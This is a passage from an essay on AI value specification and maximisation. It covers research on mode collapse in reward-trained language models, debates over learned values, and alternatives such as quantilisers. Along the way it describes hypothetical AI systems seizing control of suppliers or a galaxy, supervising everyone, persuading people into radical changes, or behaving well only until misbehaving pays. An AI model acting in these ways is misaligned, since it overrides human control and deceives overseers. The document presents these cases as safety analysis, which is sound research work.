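Nebel's account explains what is wrong with the archive. We have reason to preserve a person because continuing to live is good for them, and being stored for ever does them no good. An archive would be valuable if somebody later brought the people back, just as freezing an embryo is valuable to someone who hopes to have a child. But an agent told only to preserve minds would have no reason to restart them. Rewording the goal as "preserve people in whatever way is good for them" would help, but the agent would then need a correct theory of what is good for a person. If it believed that only pleasure was good for people, it might preserve everyone in a state of permanent bliss.

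Running the minds as software, or uploading them, raises a different problem. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running in another place. An agent that scans everyone and destroys their bodies saves a great deal of energy and harms nobody if people survive uploading, but kills everyone if they don't. The uploads' reports that they had survived wouldn't settle the question, because they would remember their old lives either way. An unsure agent could keep people's bodies alive using a trivial share of a galaxy's resources, but it would do so only if its utility function gave weight to this uncertainty.

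People also change, so an agent that preserved existing minds would need to distinguish between changes. Preventing all change would stop children from growing up and adults from learning anything or getting over a grief, but if any change were allowed, the agent could turn people into super-beneficiaries one step at a time. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to human psychology might destroy personal identity or other features that people value. Requiring consent to each step might not prevent this, because a superhumanly persuasive agent could get consent to almost anything. Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar worry about designing digital minds to approve of humanity's privileges, and ask how we would regard a proposal to shape children's preferences in that way.

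Under policy C, people would be very rich, but digital minds would vastly outnumber them. If every mind had one vote, the digital minds would control taxes and property. Shulman and Bostrom defend special protection for humans partly by comparing it with the protection societies already give to the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. The rhino precedent is worrying because, although guards keep the rhinos alive at considerable expense, the rhinos have no say in where they live or whether they breed. Most people would choose a human reserve like this over extinction, but few would say it preserved human life as they know it.

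People would keep control over their own lives only if they could make choices that the agent considered mistakes. A measure of human power, like Heitzig and Potham's, rewards an agent for leaving such choices open. A function that counts only how well each person's life goes would reward the agent for intervening whenever it could predict that this would lead to a better result, as a superintelligence usually could.

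## Loss of variety in language models trained on rewards

Developers train language models to score highly on a reward, and researchers can count how many different answers a model gives before and after this training. This makes it possible to test, in a limited way, whether maximising a score reduces variety. The test is limited because a model that gives fewer different answers doesn't destroy minds or existing works, and nobody has built an agent that could fill a galaxy with anything. Nor has anyone shown that these models maximise a fixed utility function over the state of the world. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, but that doesn't show what goals the resulting system has, if any.

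### Reward with a penalty

A language model gives a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. It first learns these probabilities by predicting huge amounts of text. The next stages, called post-training, usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers. Developers then adjust the model so that its answers earn higher rewards. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right, or from a second model that predicts which answers human raters would prefer.

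A model trained on reward alone might drift into gibberish that happened to score well, so developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the new model's probability, and $R(y)$ the reward. Training then aims to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

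The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The number $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

Without the penalty, probability would work like the budget that an agent divided between kinds A and B. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so the best model would put everything on the highest-scoring answer, another corner solution. The penalty makes the objective concave, and the best model is then a mixture. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds it in a few lines, starting from a guess:

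$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $R(y) = \beta \ln Z + \beta \ln\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$. Putting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term is the same for every model. The sum is the KL divergence from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best model, as guessed. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by the exponential of the ratio of its reward to the penalty weight.

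The exponential makes small differences in reward very important. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 0.1. The odds in favour of the better one are then $e^{0.1/\beta}$:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Odds for the better answer | Share of the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 27% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.005% |
| 0.001 | More than $10^{43}$ to 1 | Effectively nothing |

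GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe the last of these weights as a common choice. "Mode collapse" means that a model settles on one or a few answers. They argue that, at such weights, this narrow result is the correct solution to the objective the developer set.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that the penalty prevents collapse because every answer the starting model allows keeps some probability. Those answers do keep some probability, but if one answer is favoured over another by 22,000 to 1, someone who asked for 1,000 answers would probably never see the less likely one.

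If two answers have equal rewards, the exponentials cancel and the starting odds don't change, whatever the penalty weight. An answer that began 15 times as likely as another stays 15 times as likely. A rare answer can overtake a common one only if its reward is higher, and the penalty weight determines how much higher. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the more common of two good answers had a reward of 0.75 and was about 6.7 times as likely at the start as the other, which had a reward of 1. The formula makes the two equally likely when the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.25 divided by $\ln 6.7$, or about 0.13. As predicted, the rarer answer became the more likely one as the weight fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

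### Two equally good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either the number 1 or the number 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with several penalty weights and random starts. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. In most runs this was 1, which the model was already more likely to give before training.

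The formula only partly explains this. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the starting odds, so it would collapse completely onto 1 only if those odds were already extreme. A run that settled on 2 would have moved away from the optimum. In such cases, the learning process must have contributed. In a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, each training step raises a right answer's score in proportion to how often the model gives that answer. While the model still makes mistakes, the more common right answer therefore becomes even more likely relative to the rarer one. If the two start close together, chance can decide which one comes to dominate.

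*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that the penalty only counteracts it. This is right when the answers' rewards differ even slightly. When the rewards are exactly equal, every mixture of the answers has the same average reward, so maximising that average can't explain why a model stops giving one of them.

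### Raters who prefer familiar text

Human raters may rarely produce exact ties. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the lost variety to what they call typicality bias, a tendency to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as

$$R(y) = R_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y),$$

plus noise, where $R_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The starting model learned from a vast amount of human text, so the probability it gives an answer serves as a measure of how typical that answer is.

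The test for this bias used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, yet raters tended to call the more typical one more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 when one large model measured typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 when another did. This is strong evidence that raters preferred typical text, but correctness is only one part of quality. Some typical answers may have been clearer, and a rater who rewarded clarity wasn't necessarily biased.

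Putting the biased reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{R_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose two answers are equally good, one is twice as likely at the start, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. With unbiased raters the odds would stay at 2 to 1. With the bias, they rise to 4 to 1 at a penalty weight of 0.1, and to 2,048 to 1 at a weight of 0.01. (The measured values of 0.57 and 0.65 don't fit straight into this example, because they come from the average log-probability per token, a word or part of a word, and not from that of the whole answer.)

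The form of the objective and the bias in the data therefore reduce variety in different ways. Even if raters were perfectly fair, the exponential would leave almost no room for an answer slightly worse than the best. Typicality bias removes answers that are just as good as those that remain. A developer could reduce the first effect with a heavier penalty, but this would also keep more bad answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that collecting more ratings wouldn't fix the second, since a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would reproduce their bias.

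### How similar the answers are

The best-known measurements come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers selected 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as writing a motto or a product description. They collected 50 answers to each request from every model they tested, and their main results cover 25 models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored the similarity of each pair of answers, where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a page about success and wealth.

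Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, which they offered only as a guide to the scale. This is a very undemanding comparison, since two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles an advertisement. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, the share above 0.8 was still two to three times as large, so part of the effect remained.

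They also counted the metaphors in 750 answers from 15 newer models that were asked for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, compared with 90% in the original study's data. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2, but this was raised by models that listed several suggestions. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, it was 1.9.

People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so this could accurately reflect human habits. Neither study includes a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. No human comparison is needed when a prompt calls for an even choice among several options, because the correct distribution is known in advance. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*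 (2026) found that models chose the same option more than 94% of the time in such cases, even though, as the title indicates, they could describe the right distribution.

### When models lose variety

To show that rewards made a model's answers more alike, researchers have to compare the same model at different stages of training, because similarity in the finished model could have other causes. In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues found that training on human preferences made summaries less varied, although it helped the model cope with unfamiliar inputs. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras made a much more detailed comparison of 13 versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate stages. They collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

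The versions belong to three families. Think imitates worked reasoning from two other models, Instruct learns from a broader set of examples, and RL-Zero skips imitation and goes straight to rewards. The second stage for Think and Instruct is preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The changes below are percentages of the starting model's variety:

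| Family | Imitation | Preference optimisation | Reward training | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety in Think and Instruct came from imitation, which involves no reward. That makes it hard to treat lost variety in language models as a simple case of maximisation. However, the two models that Think imitated had been trained on rewards, so Think may have inherited some of their narrowness. Training on narrow examples can also give a model very specific habits. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that other researchers traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

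RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety even though its training had no penalty. This does not necessarily contradict the theory, because the formula describes the end of a successful search and RL-Zero's training stopped well short of that. It solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. It may have stayed varied partly because it had not yet learned to score well. The type of reward also mattered, since versions rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of their variety, while those rewarded for writing working computer code kept 88%.

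Other models lose variety at other stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also cites a study in which preference optimisation destroyed variety but imitation did not. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match, so losing variety isn't inevitable.

Some of the lost variety was worthless because it came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, compared with about 60% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following instructions. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes a programming study in which models trained on preferences produced a wider range of working programs than the starting models, mainly because more of their programs worked.

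This excuse is weaker for stories, which have no correct answer. The starting model's 16 stories counted as 6.9 different ones on a measure that, like some diversity indices, corrects for similarity. The finished Think and Instruct models' stories counted as about 2.6. Their vocabulary was more varied than the starting model's, so a reader might not have noticed the sameness from the wording alone. A language model judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time, but Jiang and colleagues found that such judges agree less well with people when people's tastes differ, as they often do with stories.

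### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to change the request. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends asking for several answers with their probabilities, for example five jokes instead of one. The most typical reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke, but for five it is a varied list. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, and human raters also found them more diverse. The basic method lowered quality scores, especially in smaller models, but more elaborate versions raised them in larger ones. In a related test, the approach recovered about two-thirds of the starting model's variety, so many of the missing answers were still in the model after training but had become hard to reach.

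Other changes to the request have worked less well. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five, including telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The answers were more spread out on the numerical measures, and the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and they didn't check whether quality suffered. Karouzos and colleagues stopped Think from reasoning before it answered. Its accuracy fell by up to 32 percentage points, and almost none of the variety returned. They conclude that changes after training can't solve the problem on their own, but they didn't test requests for several answers at once.

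Developers can instead change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues choose a threshold for a good answer, and take the good answer $z$ that the starting model finds most likely. Every good answer $y$ then receives the reward

$$R(z) + \beta \ln\frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

In the formula for the optimum, the added logarithm exactly cancels the answer's starting probability, so all good answers become equally likely. The change is small, since at a penalty weight of 0.01 an answer 1,000 times rarer than $z$ gets a bonus of only about 0.07.

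With this reward, many runs of the task with two numbers produced 1 and 2 almost equally often without losing accuracy. The results were less clear for a chatbot trained on creative requests. The best version gave 4.6 distinct answers on average, against 3.9 to 4.0 for the standard methods, and scored higher on a reward model not used in training. It scored slightly lower than the best standard method on the reward used in training, and its answers were no more varied in meaning. In a search for drug molecules, the new reward similarly led to slightly more high-scoring molecules but no wider a range of chemical structures. Making all good answers equally likely doesn't add much variety if most of them are near-copies.

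*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by its current probability. If each training step treats the divided reward as a fixed number, the model climbs towards the maximum of

$$\sum_y R(y)\,\ln \pi(y),$$

where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. This is the logarithm that protected inefficient kinds of mind earlier, and it is just as generous here. Answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9 get odds of 10 to 9. But if there is one excellent answer with a reward of 1 and 1,000 poor ones with 0.01 each, the poor ones together get ten times the probability of the excellent one. The method is safe only if bad answers earn almost nothing, or if there are few of them.

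A third approach keeps the reward for correct answers and adds a separate one for variety. *MaD-RL* (2026) counts how often each outcome occurs among a model's answers and rewards the model for matching a target distribution. Giving this second reward too much weight would make correctness less important. Somebody must also supply the target, which is half and half for a choice between 1 and 2, but nobody has a comparable figure for what share of stories should be about lighthouses.

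## Whether maximisation or the specification of values is at fault

Anyone who sets a target for variety, whether in stories or across a galaxy, is specifying values. If specification is the only difficulty, an agent could safely maximise a correctly specified utility function. Some researchers think maximising is itself the mistake, because a powerful search will find the errors in any function that people can write or teach. They would rather build agents that don't pursue any function to its limit.

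### A maximiser that lets people change

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an outcome can be a whole history, so an agent can value a varied and changing world without breaking any axiom. Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI alignment, uses this to imagine a utopia-maximiser, an agent with a fixed utility function that ranks highest the outcomes people would enjoy living in.

Ruthenis starts with an example in which one person loves pizza and hates seafood so much that its mere existence offends them, while another has the opposite tastes. No world is perfect for both, but both could live happily in one where they can eat what they like and never encounter the food they hate. Both want tasty food, even though they disagree about which dishes are tasty. Ruthenis hypothesises that most people's preferences converge like this if we describe them abstractly enough, perhaps on human flourishing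 or on people's power to get what they want.

Abstraction also makes the set of best worlds very large. Even a paperclip maximiser would be indifferent to how its paperclips orbited one another or how their atoms moved. A utopia-maximiser would likewise be indifferent between a vast number of histories in which people change, form new relationships and reorganise their societies. It would have no reason to freeze humanity in place or to fill the galaxy with copies of whoever was most capable of happiness. It would intervene only to prevent terrible outcomes.

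In the simplest version, $S$ is the set of acceptable histories, and a history has utility 1 if it is in $S$ and 0 otherwise. Expected utility is then the probability that the history is in $S$.

Such an agent would still maximise the probability of staying in $S$. Suppose a free society has a 1% chance of eventually leaving $S$, and a closely supervised one has a 0.1% chance. The agent scores 0.99 with freedom and 0.999 with supervision, so it will supervise everybody unless close supervision itself falls outside $S$. The widget-making AI with a target of exactly 15 took control of its suppliers for the same reason. And if $S$ contains even one monoculture, the agent might choose it because a uniform world is easier to guard. The design works only if whoever defines $S$ has thought of both problems.

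A reader objected that agreement at an abstract level may be worth very little. Almost everyone would choose a good world over a bad one, but people who disagree about which worlds are good share only the word "good". Ruthenis replied that useful abstractions come from the world, not from whoever describes it. For example, anyone given the position of every particle in two orbiting stars would find that the system behaves like two bodies. This is plausible for stars and perhaps for food, but less so for flourishing, because a hedonist and a defender of friendship could agree on every physical fact about a universe of hedonium and still disagree about whether anyone in it was flourishing.

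Another difficulty, according to Ruthenis, is that people care how their own preferences get combined. Someone who wants to be good but would enjoy stealing may want to lose the urge altogether rather than accept a compromise that allows harmless thefts. If many preferences are like this, the only way to work out a person's values may be to simulate their whole mind, and the result could depend on the order in which the simulated person met new ideas.

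Ruthenis would combine different people's values by multiplying their utilities instead of adding them. A super-beneficiary's gains then couldn't make up for somebody else getting nothing, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Maximising the product of utilities is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, the rule that gave eight billion people equal numbers of planets.

### Whether its function is simple

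A program that could calculate human flourishing from the positions of atoms would be enormous, even though "maximise human flourishing" is only three words long. The genome gives a rough estimate of how much information human values contain. If evolution put our values there, describing them can't take more information than the genome holds, which is about 750 megabytes (three billion letters at two bits each). The true figure could be higher, because upbringing and culture also shape what people want, or lower, because most of the genome has nothing to do with values. But even a small fraction of 750 megabytes would be far longer than the formula for total happiness.

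The length of a description also depends on what its reader already knows. If an agent has a model of the world, $M$, the relevant length is $K(U \mid M)$, that of the shortest program that produces the utility function $U$ when $M$ is available. Suppose $M$ contains a million concepts and flourishing is one of them. Picking out flourishing takes about 20 bits, since $2^{20}$ is roughly a million. The description of a utopia-maximiser's function could therefore be long for a programmer starting from nothing but very short for an agent that already understood people.

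This is why the complexity-of-value thesis makes an exception for instructions to learn human values. But it takes just as few bits to pick out a neighbouring concept, such as what people call flourishing, or what would make them press an approval button. A short description doesn't show which concept the agent has picked, so the designer needs some other way to tell.

### Values learned from data

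Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had made specification much easier than Yudkowsky and Soares had expected. He separated three things that people often run together:

- An AI may understand human values without anyone being able to make use of that understanding.
- People may have a function that they can consult, and that tells them how good any outcome is.
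- An AI may care about making outcomes good by that function.

Barnett's claim was about the function that people can consult. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, generally gave sensible answers to ethical questions and did what its users meant. Barnett didn't expect AI systems in the near future to make the kind of mistake that Yudkowsky and Soares had described. In an older essay of Yudkowsky's, a genie is asked to move someone's mother further from the centre of a burning building, and gets her out in a way that harms her. In a similar story used by Soares, a magic broom told to fill a cauldron floods the room. Barnett thought people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. In his view, the complexity of value shows only that people must teach values to an AI instead of writing them out by hand.

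Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what humans would approve of. Getting something into an AI's preferences is a different task from getting it into the AI's predictions, and the complexity of human values makes mistakes in the preferences more likely. Barnett had said explicitly that he was not claiming GPT-4 cared about human values, so much of the argument was about what Yudkowsky and his colleagues had believed years earlier.

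In the exchange that followed, one reader summed up Barnett's position as the claim that calling GPT and asking it what's good is a very short specification of human values. A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short specification, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others thought this comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model built into an AI could share the AI's knowledge and follow its reasoning.

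Another reader asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't also have them. A third accepted that language models care about people's preferences, in some sense, but asked whether this would still be true once the models were far more capable and worked alone on long tasks. That seems the right question, since a system can behave well because it cares about people or because bad behaviour hasn't yet been worthwhile, and we can't tell which from ordinary conversations.

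A function that people can consult still needs to be accurate about outcomes unlike any that exist now. Barnett's standard was the judgement of an ordinary person, which is reliable about burned mothers and flooded rooms. But few people have thought about whether a galaxy of simulated villages is better than one of hedonium. Ordinary judgement may still be enough for keeping people alive. A function that always gave a terrible score to killing everyone would be useful to a designer even if its scores for hedonium were worthless. Yudkowsky has said that he is asking only for an AI that doesn't almost certainly kill everybody, not for perfect values, and that current techniques can't deliver even this.

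Research on language models from 2025 and 2026 gives some reasons to doubt that learned values would protect variety. Zhang and colleagues found a typicality bias in human raters. If a reward model shared that bias, even slightly, a maximiser would choose the more typical of two equally good answers every time. The model judge that preferred Olmo 3's increasingly similar stories points to another problem, which is that a judge comparing single stories cannot detect that a model keeps producing the same one.

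These experiments are about text, but a designer could ask a model to compare whole worlds directly. A model trained on people's reactions to MacAskill's examples may well rank Variety above Homogeneity. The designer would then need to use those judgements of whole worlds as the objective, rather than the sum of separate judgements of each life.

### What a powerful search finds

The strongest reason to blame maximisation is that choosing the plan with the highest estimated value tends to select an overestimate. Suppose an agent considers a million plans whose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate is off by a random error drawn from the same distribution. The highest estimate will be about 6.9, and on average half of that is error. The chosen plan is therefore worth about 3.4, while the best plan available is worth about 4.9.

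The agent does worse than it expected, but still far better than if it had chosen at random. A single huge overestimate would remove this advantage, as in the earlier example of the million futures. If the plans the agent overrates also tend to be harmful, as in the example where a future that seems happy contains no consciousness, it will do worse than chance.

Better specification makes such errors rarer, but a more capable agent considers more plans, including strange ones that no designer has checked. Some critics conclude that an agent shouldn't maximise expected utility at all. Their view requires rejecting at least one axiom of the theorem, or the idea that an agent must do whatever it most prefers.

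### Independence and the fair coin

*On The Independence Axiom* notes that the theorem's conclusion depends more on independence than on the other three axioms. The article compares the debate to the history of geometry, in which Euclid's flat space seemed the only possibility until physicists found that a different kind of space described the universe better.

Independence implies that an agent can't strictly prefer a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes. The proof takes two steps:

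1. Suppose outcome $X$ is at least as good as outcome $Y$. By independence, this ranking survives when we mix each of them with $X$ at even odds.
2. Mixing $X$ with $X$ just gives $X$. So $X$ is at least as good as a coin toss between $X$ and $Y$.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond gave an example in which this seems wrong. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single kidney. It would be equally good for either to get it, so by independence a coin toss is exactly as good as giving it to Ann. Many people think the toss is better, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

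The economist John Harsanyi, who had used the axioms to argue for utilitarianism, didn't accept this. He asked what an observer would choose without knowing whether they would turn out to be Ann or Bob. If Ann gets the kidney without a toss, the observer has a one in two chance of being Ann and getting it. If there is a toss, the observer has a one in four chance of being Ann and winning, and the same chance of being Bob and winning, so the total is still one in two. Harsanyi's critics answer that a society should follow its own standards of fairness, even if these differ from the rules for an individual's own choices.

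A maximiser can still favour the toss if its outcomes include how they came about. "Bob goes without after losing a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "Bob goes without because nobody considered him", and the agent can give it a higher utility. This satisfies independence. But if we can always redescribe the outcomes, almost any behaviour will fit the axioms, and we can no longer use them to predict much about how an agent will act.

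The restriction is less serious for variety than it looks. As with the all-poet and all-mathematician worlds, wanting variety is no reason to favour a coin toss between two monocultures. If the agent tossed a separate coin for each of 100 billion planets, the galaxy would almost certainly be half A and half B to within a thousandth of a per cent. That galaxy would be varied whichever planets got A, and a maximiser can value it as highly as its designer likes.

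### Multiplying instead of adding

Scott Garrabrant, in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, rejects independence outright. ("VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern.) His agent works with several utility functions, which might belong to different people or to different parts of one mind. It finds the expected utility of an option by each function and then takes a geometric average, which means multiplying where an ordinary average adds. With two functions of equal weight, the score is

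$$\sqrt{E[u_1]\;E[u_2]}.$$

Giving the kidney to Ann scores $\sqrt{1 \times 0} = 0$. Tossing a coin scores $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5$, so this agent strictly prefers the toss to either of its outcomes. Economists use a similar product to describe fair bargains.

The method protects every party from getting nothing, but it doesn't reliably produce variety. Suppose one function counts the share of the galaxy that goes to A, and the other counts the share that goes to B:

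| Option | Expected share of A | Expected share of B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin toss between all A and all B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A galaxy that is half A and half B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent is indifferent between a mixed galaxy and an even chance of either monoculture. If each function used the square root of the share, the mixed galaxy would score about 0.71 against 0.5 for the gamble, and the agent would choose it, but the variety would then come from the functions' concavity.

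Garrabrant's agent can also have trouble acting on the toss. Once the coin has come up heads, giving the kidney to Ann scores 0 again, and another toss scores 0.5. The agent would keep tossing until both patients died, and would pay a small fee for each toss. It can avoid this by sticking to the first result, but its past decisions then have to override its present scores.

Another proposal keeps a single utility function but maximises its geometric average over possible outcomes. This works well for a gamble with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one. If an Earth is worth 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 1.02, so an agent that maximises the ordinary average accepts it. The geometric average is zero, so an agent that maximises that instead refuses. But any plan with even the slightest chance of a worthless outcome also scores zero, and every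 real plan has some such chance. The agent could rank plans first by their chance of a worthless outcome, but it would then give up any amount of good to reduce that chance by a trillionth. The method also has no sensible way to handle negative utilities, so it can't easily account for suffering.

### Preferences with gaps

Defenders of the axioms often argue that a trader could exploit an agent which breaks them. The agent would accept each exchange in a series that left it with less than it started with. Advanced AI systems would presumably learn to avoid this, so they would end up maximising expected utility.

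The philosopher Adam Bales examined this argument in 2023 and concluded that it fails. He thinks we can still learn something about advanced AI from more careful versions, but that researchers should use several models of such systems rather than one. The goals an AI comes to have, if any, may sometimes matter more than how it makes decisions.

An agent with incomplete preferences can break an axiom without losing out. Suppose an agent has no preference between a galaxy of poets and a galaxy of mathematicians, and still has none when the poets' galaxy is slightly improved. Its preferences are incomplete, because an agent that was exactly indifferent between the original galaxies would prefer the improved one.

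A trader might try to exploit the gap with two exchanges. The agent starts with the improved poets' galaxy and exchanges it for the mathematicians' galaxy, since it doesn't prefer either. It then exchanges that for the original poets' galaxy, which is worse than the one it started with. The agent can block the second exchange by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This avoids the loss without filling the gaps in its preferences, though the agent's earlier choices now limit what it may choose.

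Gaps in an agent's preferences would stop tiny differences in efficiency from deciding the outcome. A linear maximiser drops kind B as soon as A is slightly better, whereas an agent with a gap between them could keep B even at a yield of 0.99. But it could also choose the monoculture without violating any of its preferences. If its preferences also had a gap between people's survival and their replacement, it could choose the replacement. A designer who wanted variety or survival would have to add a preference for it.

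### Choosing from the best few per cent

The quantiliser, described earlier, picks at random from the few per cent of options it rates highest. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the quantiliser depends on a base distribution $\gamma$, which gives the probability of each action if the agent weren't optimising. One could base $\gamma$ on how often people take each action. The quantiliser sorts the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution and draws an action from that fraction.

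The agent can't make any action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. If $c(a)$ is the harm that action $a$ causes, which the utility function may have missed entirely, then

$$\text{expected harm} \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

When a quantiliser chooses from the top 1% of plans, expected harm is at most 100 times what it would be if the agent just imitated people. If people choose a catastrophic plan one time in a million, the quantiliser does so at most one time in 10,000. If people choose one as often as one time in 50, the bound is 2, which gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1.

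A quantiliser gives up little performance on a single decision. If the value of people's plans follows a bell curve, an average plan from the top 1% is about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. The bound also applies to the decision to build another AI. An agent that aims only for a good enough result might build a maximiser to get it, but a quantiliser is unlikely to build one if people rarely do.

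*When to use quantilization* explains when quantilising is the best available policy. Suppose we know only that the hidden harm in people's behaviour is small on average. Any rule that chooses some action much more often than people do could then go badly wrong, because all the hidden harm might lie in that action. No other rule has a better guarantee than the quantiliser's. If we also knew that no single action could do much harm, maximising might make more sense.

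*When to use quantilization* also points out that the guarantee disappears if actions can have huge hidden benefits as well as huge hidden harms. Suppose one plan in 100 does 1,000 units of hidden good and another one in 100 does 1,000 units of hidden harm. People's plans then look harmless on average, but the top 1% might consist entirely of harmful plans, so only pure imitation is safe. Huge hidden effects in both directions may be the more realistic assumption for an AI acting with full independence in the world, where small actions can have vast consequences.

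MIRI acknowledges that repeated choices are another weakness. An agent that draws from the top 1% at each of ten steps can multiply the probability of a particular sequence of steps by up to $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$. Choosing one complete plan at the start avoids this, but there are far too many for an agent to sort.

Nobody has a good method of building quantilisers from today's models, either. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a supporter of risk-averse AI called training a quantiliser an open problem, and preferred to give an AI diminishing returns from resources, which is compatible with expected utility maximisation. For example, if $x$ units of resources have a utility of $x/(x+1)$, a promised payment of 9 units is worth 0.9, while a 50% chance of seizing a galaxy is worth less than 0.5. Such an AI would take the payment rather than try to seize the galaxy, so a well-chosen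 utility function can sometimes limit what a maximiser does.

Whether a quantiliser keeps kind B depends on $\gamma$. Suppose the agent divides 100 units between A and B using the linear total, and that every division is equally likely under $\gamma$. The top 1% of divisions all give A between 99 and 100 units, so the result is practically a monoculture. If $\gamma$ instead reflects people who usually split the resources about evenly, with a standard deviation of 5 units, an average draw from the top 1% gives A about 63 units and B about 37. B keeps this share because of human habits, since the utility function only shifts resources towards A.

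### Aiming for a set amount

Aspiration-based agents avoid maximising in a different way. Such an agent tries to make the expected amount of something equal to a target, rather than as large as possible. For example, suppose an agent wants four apples and can walk to a market where it can buy either three or six. It goes there and buys three with probability 2/3 and six with probability 1/3, so on average it gets $2 + 2 = 4$.

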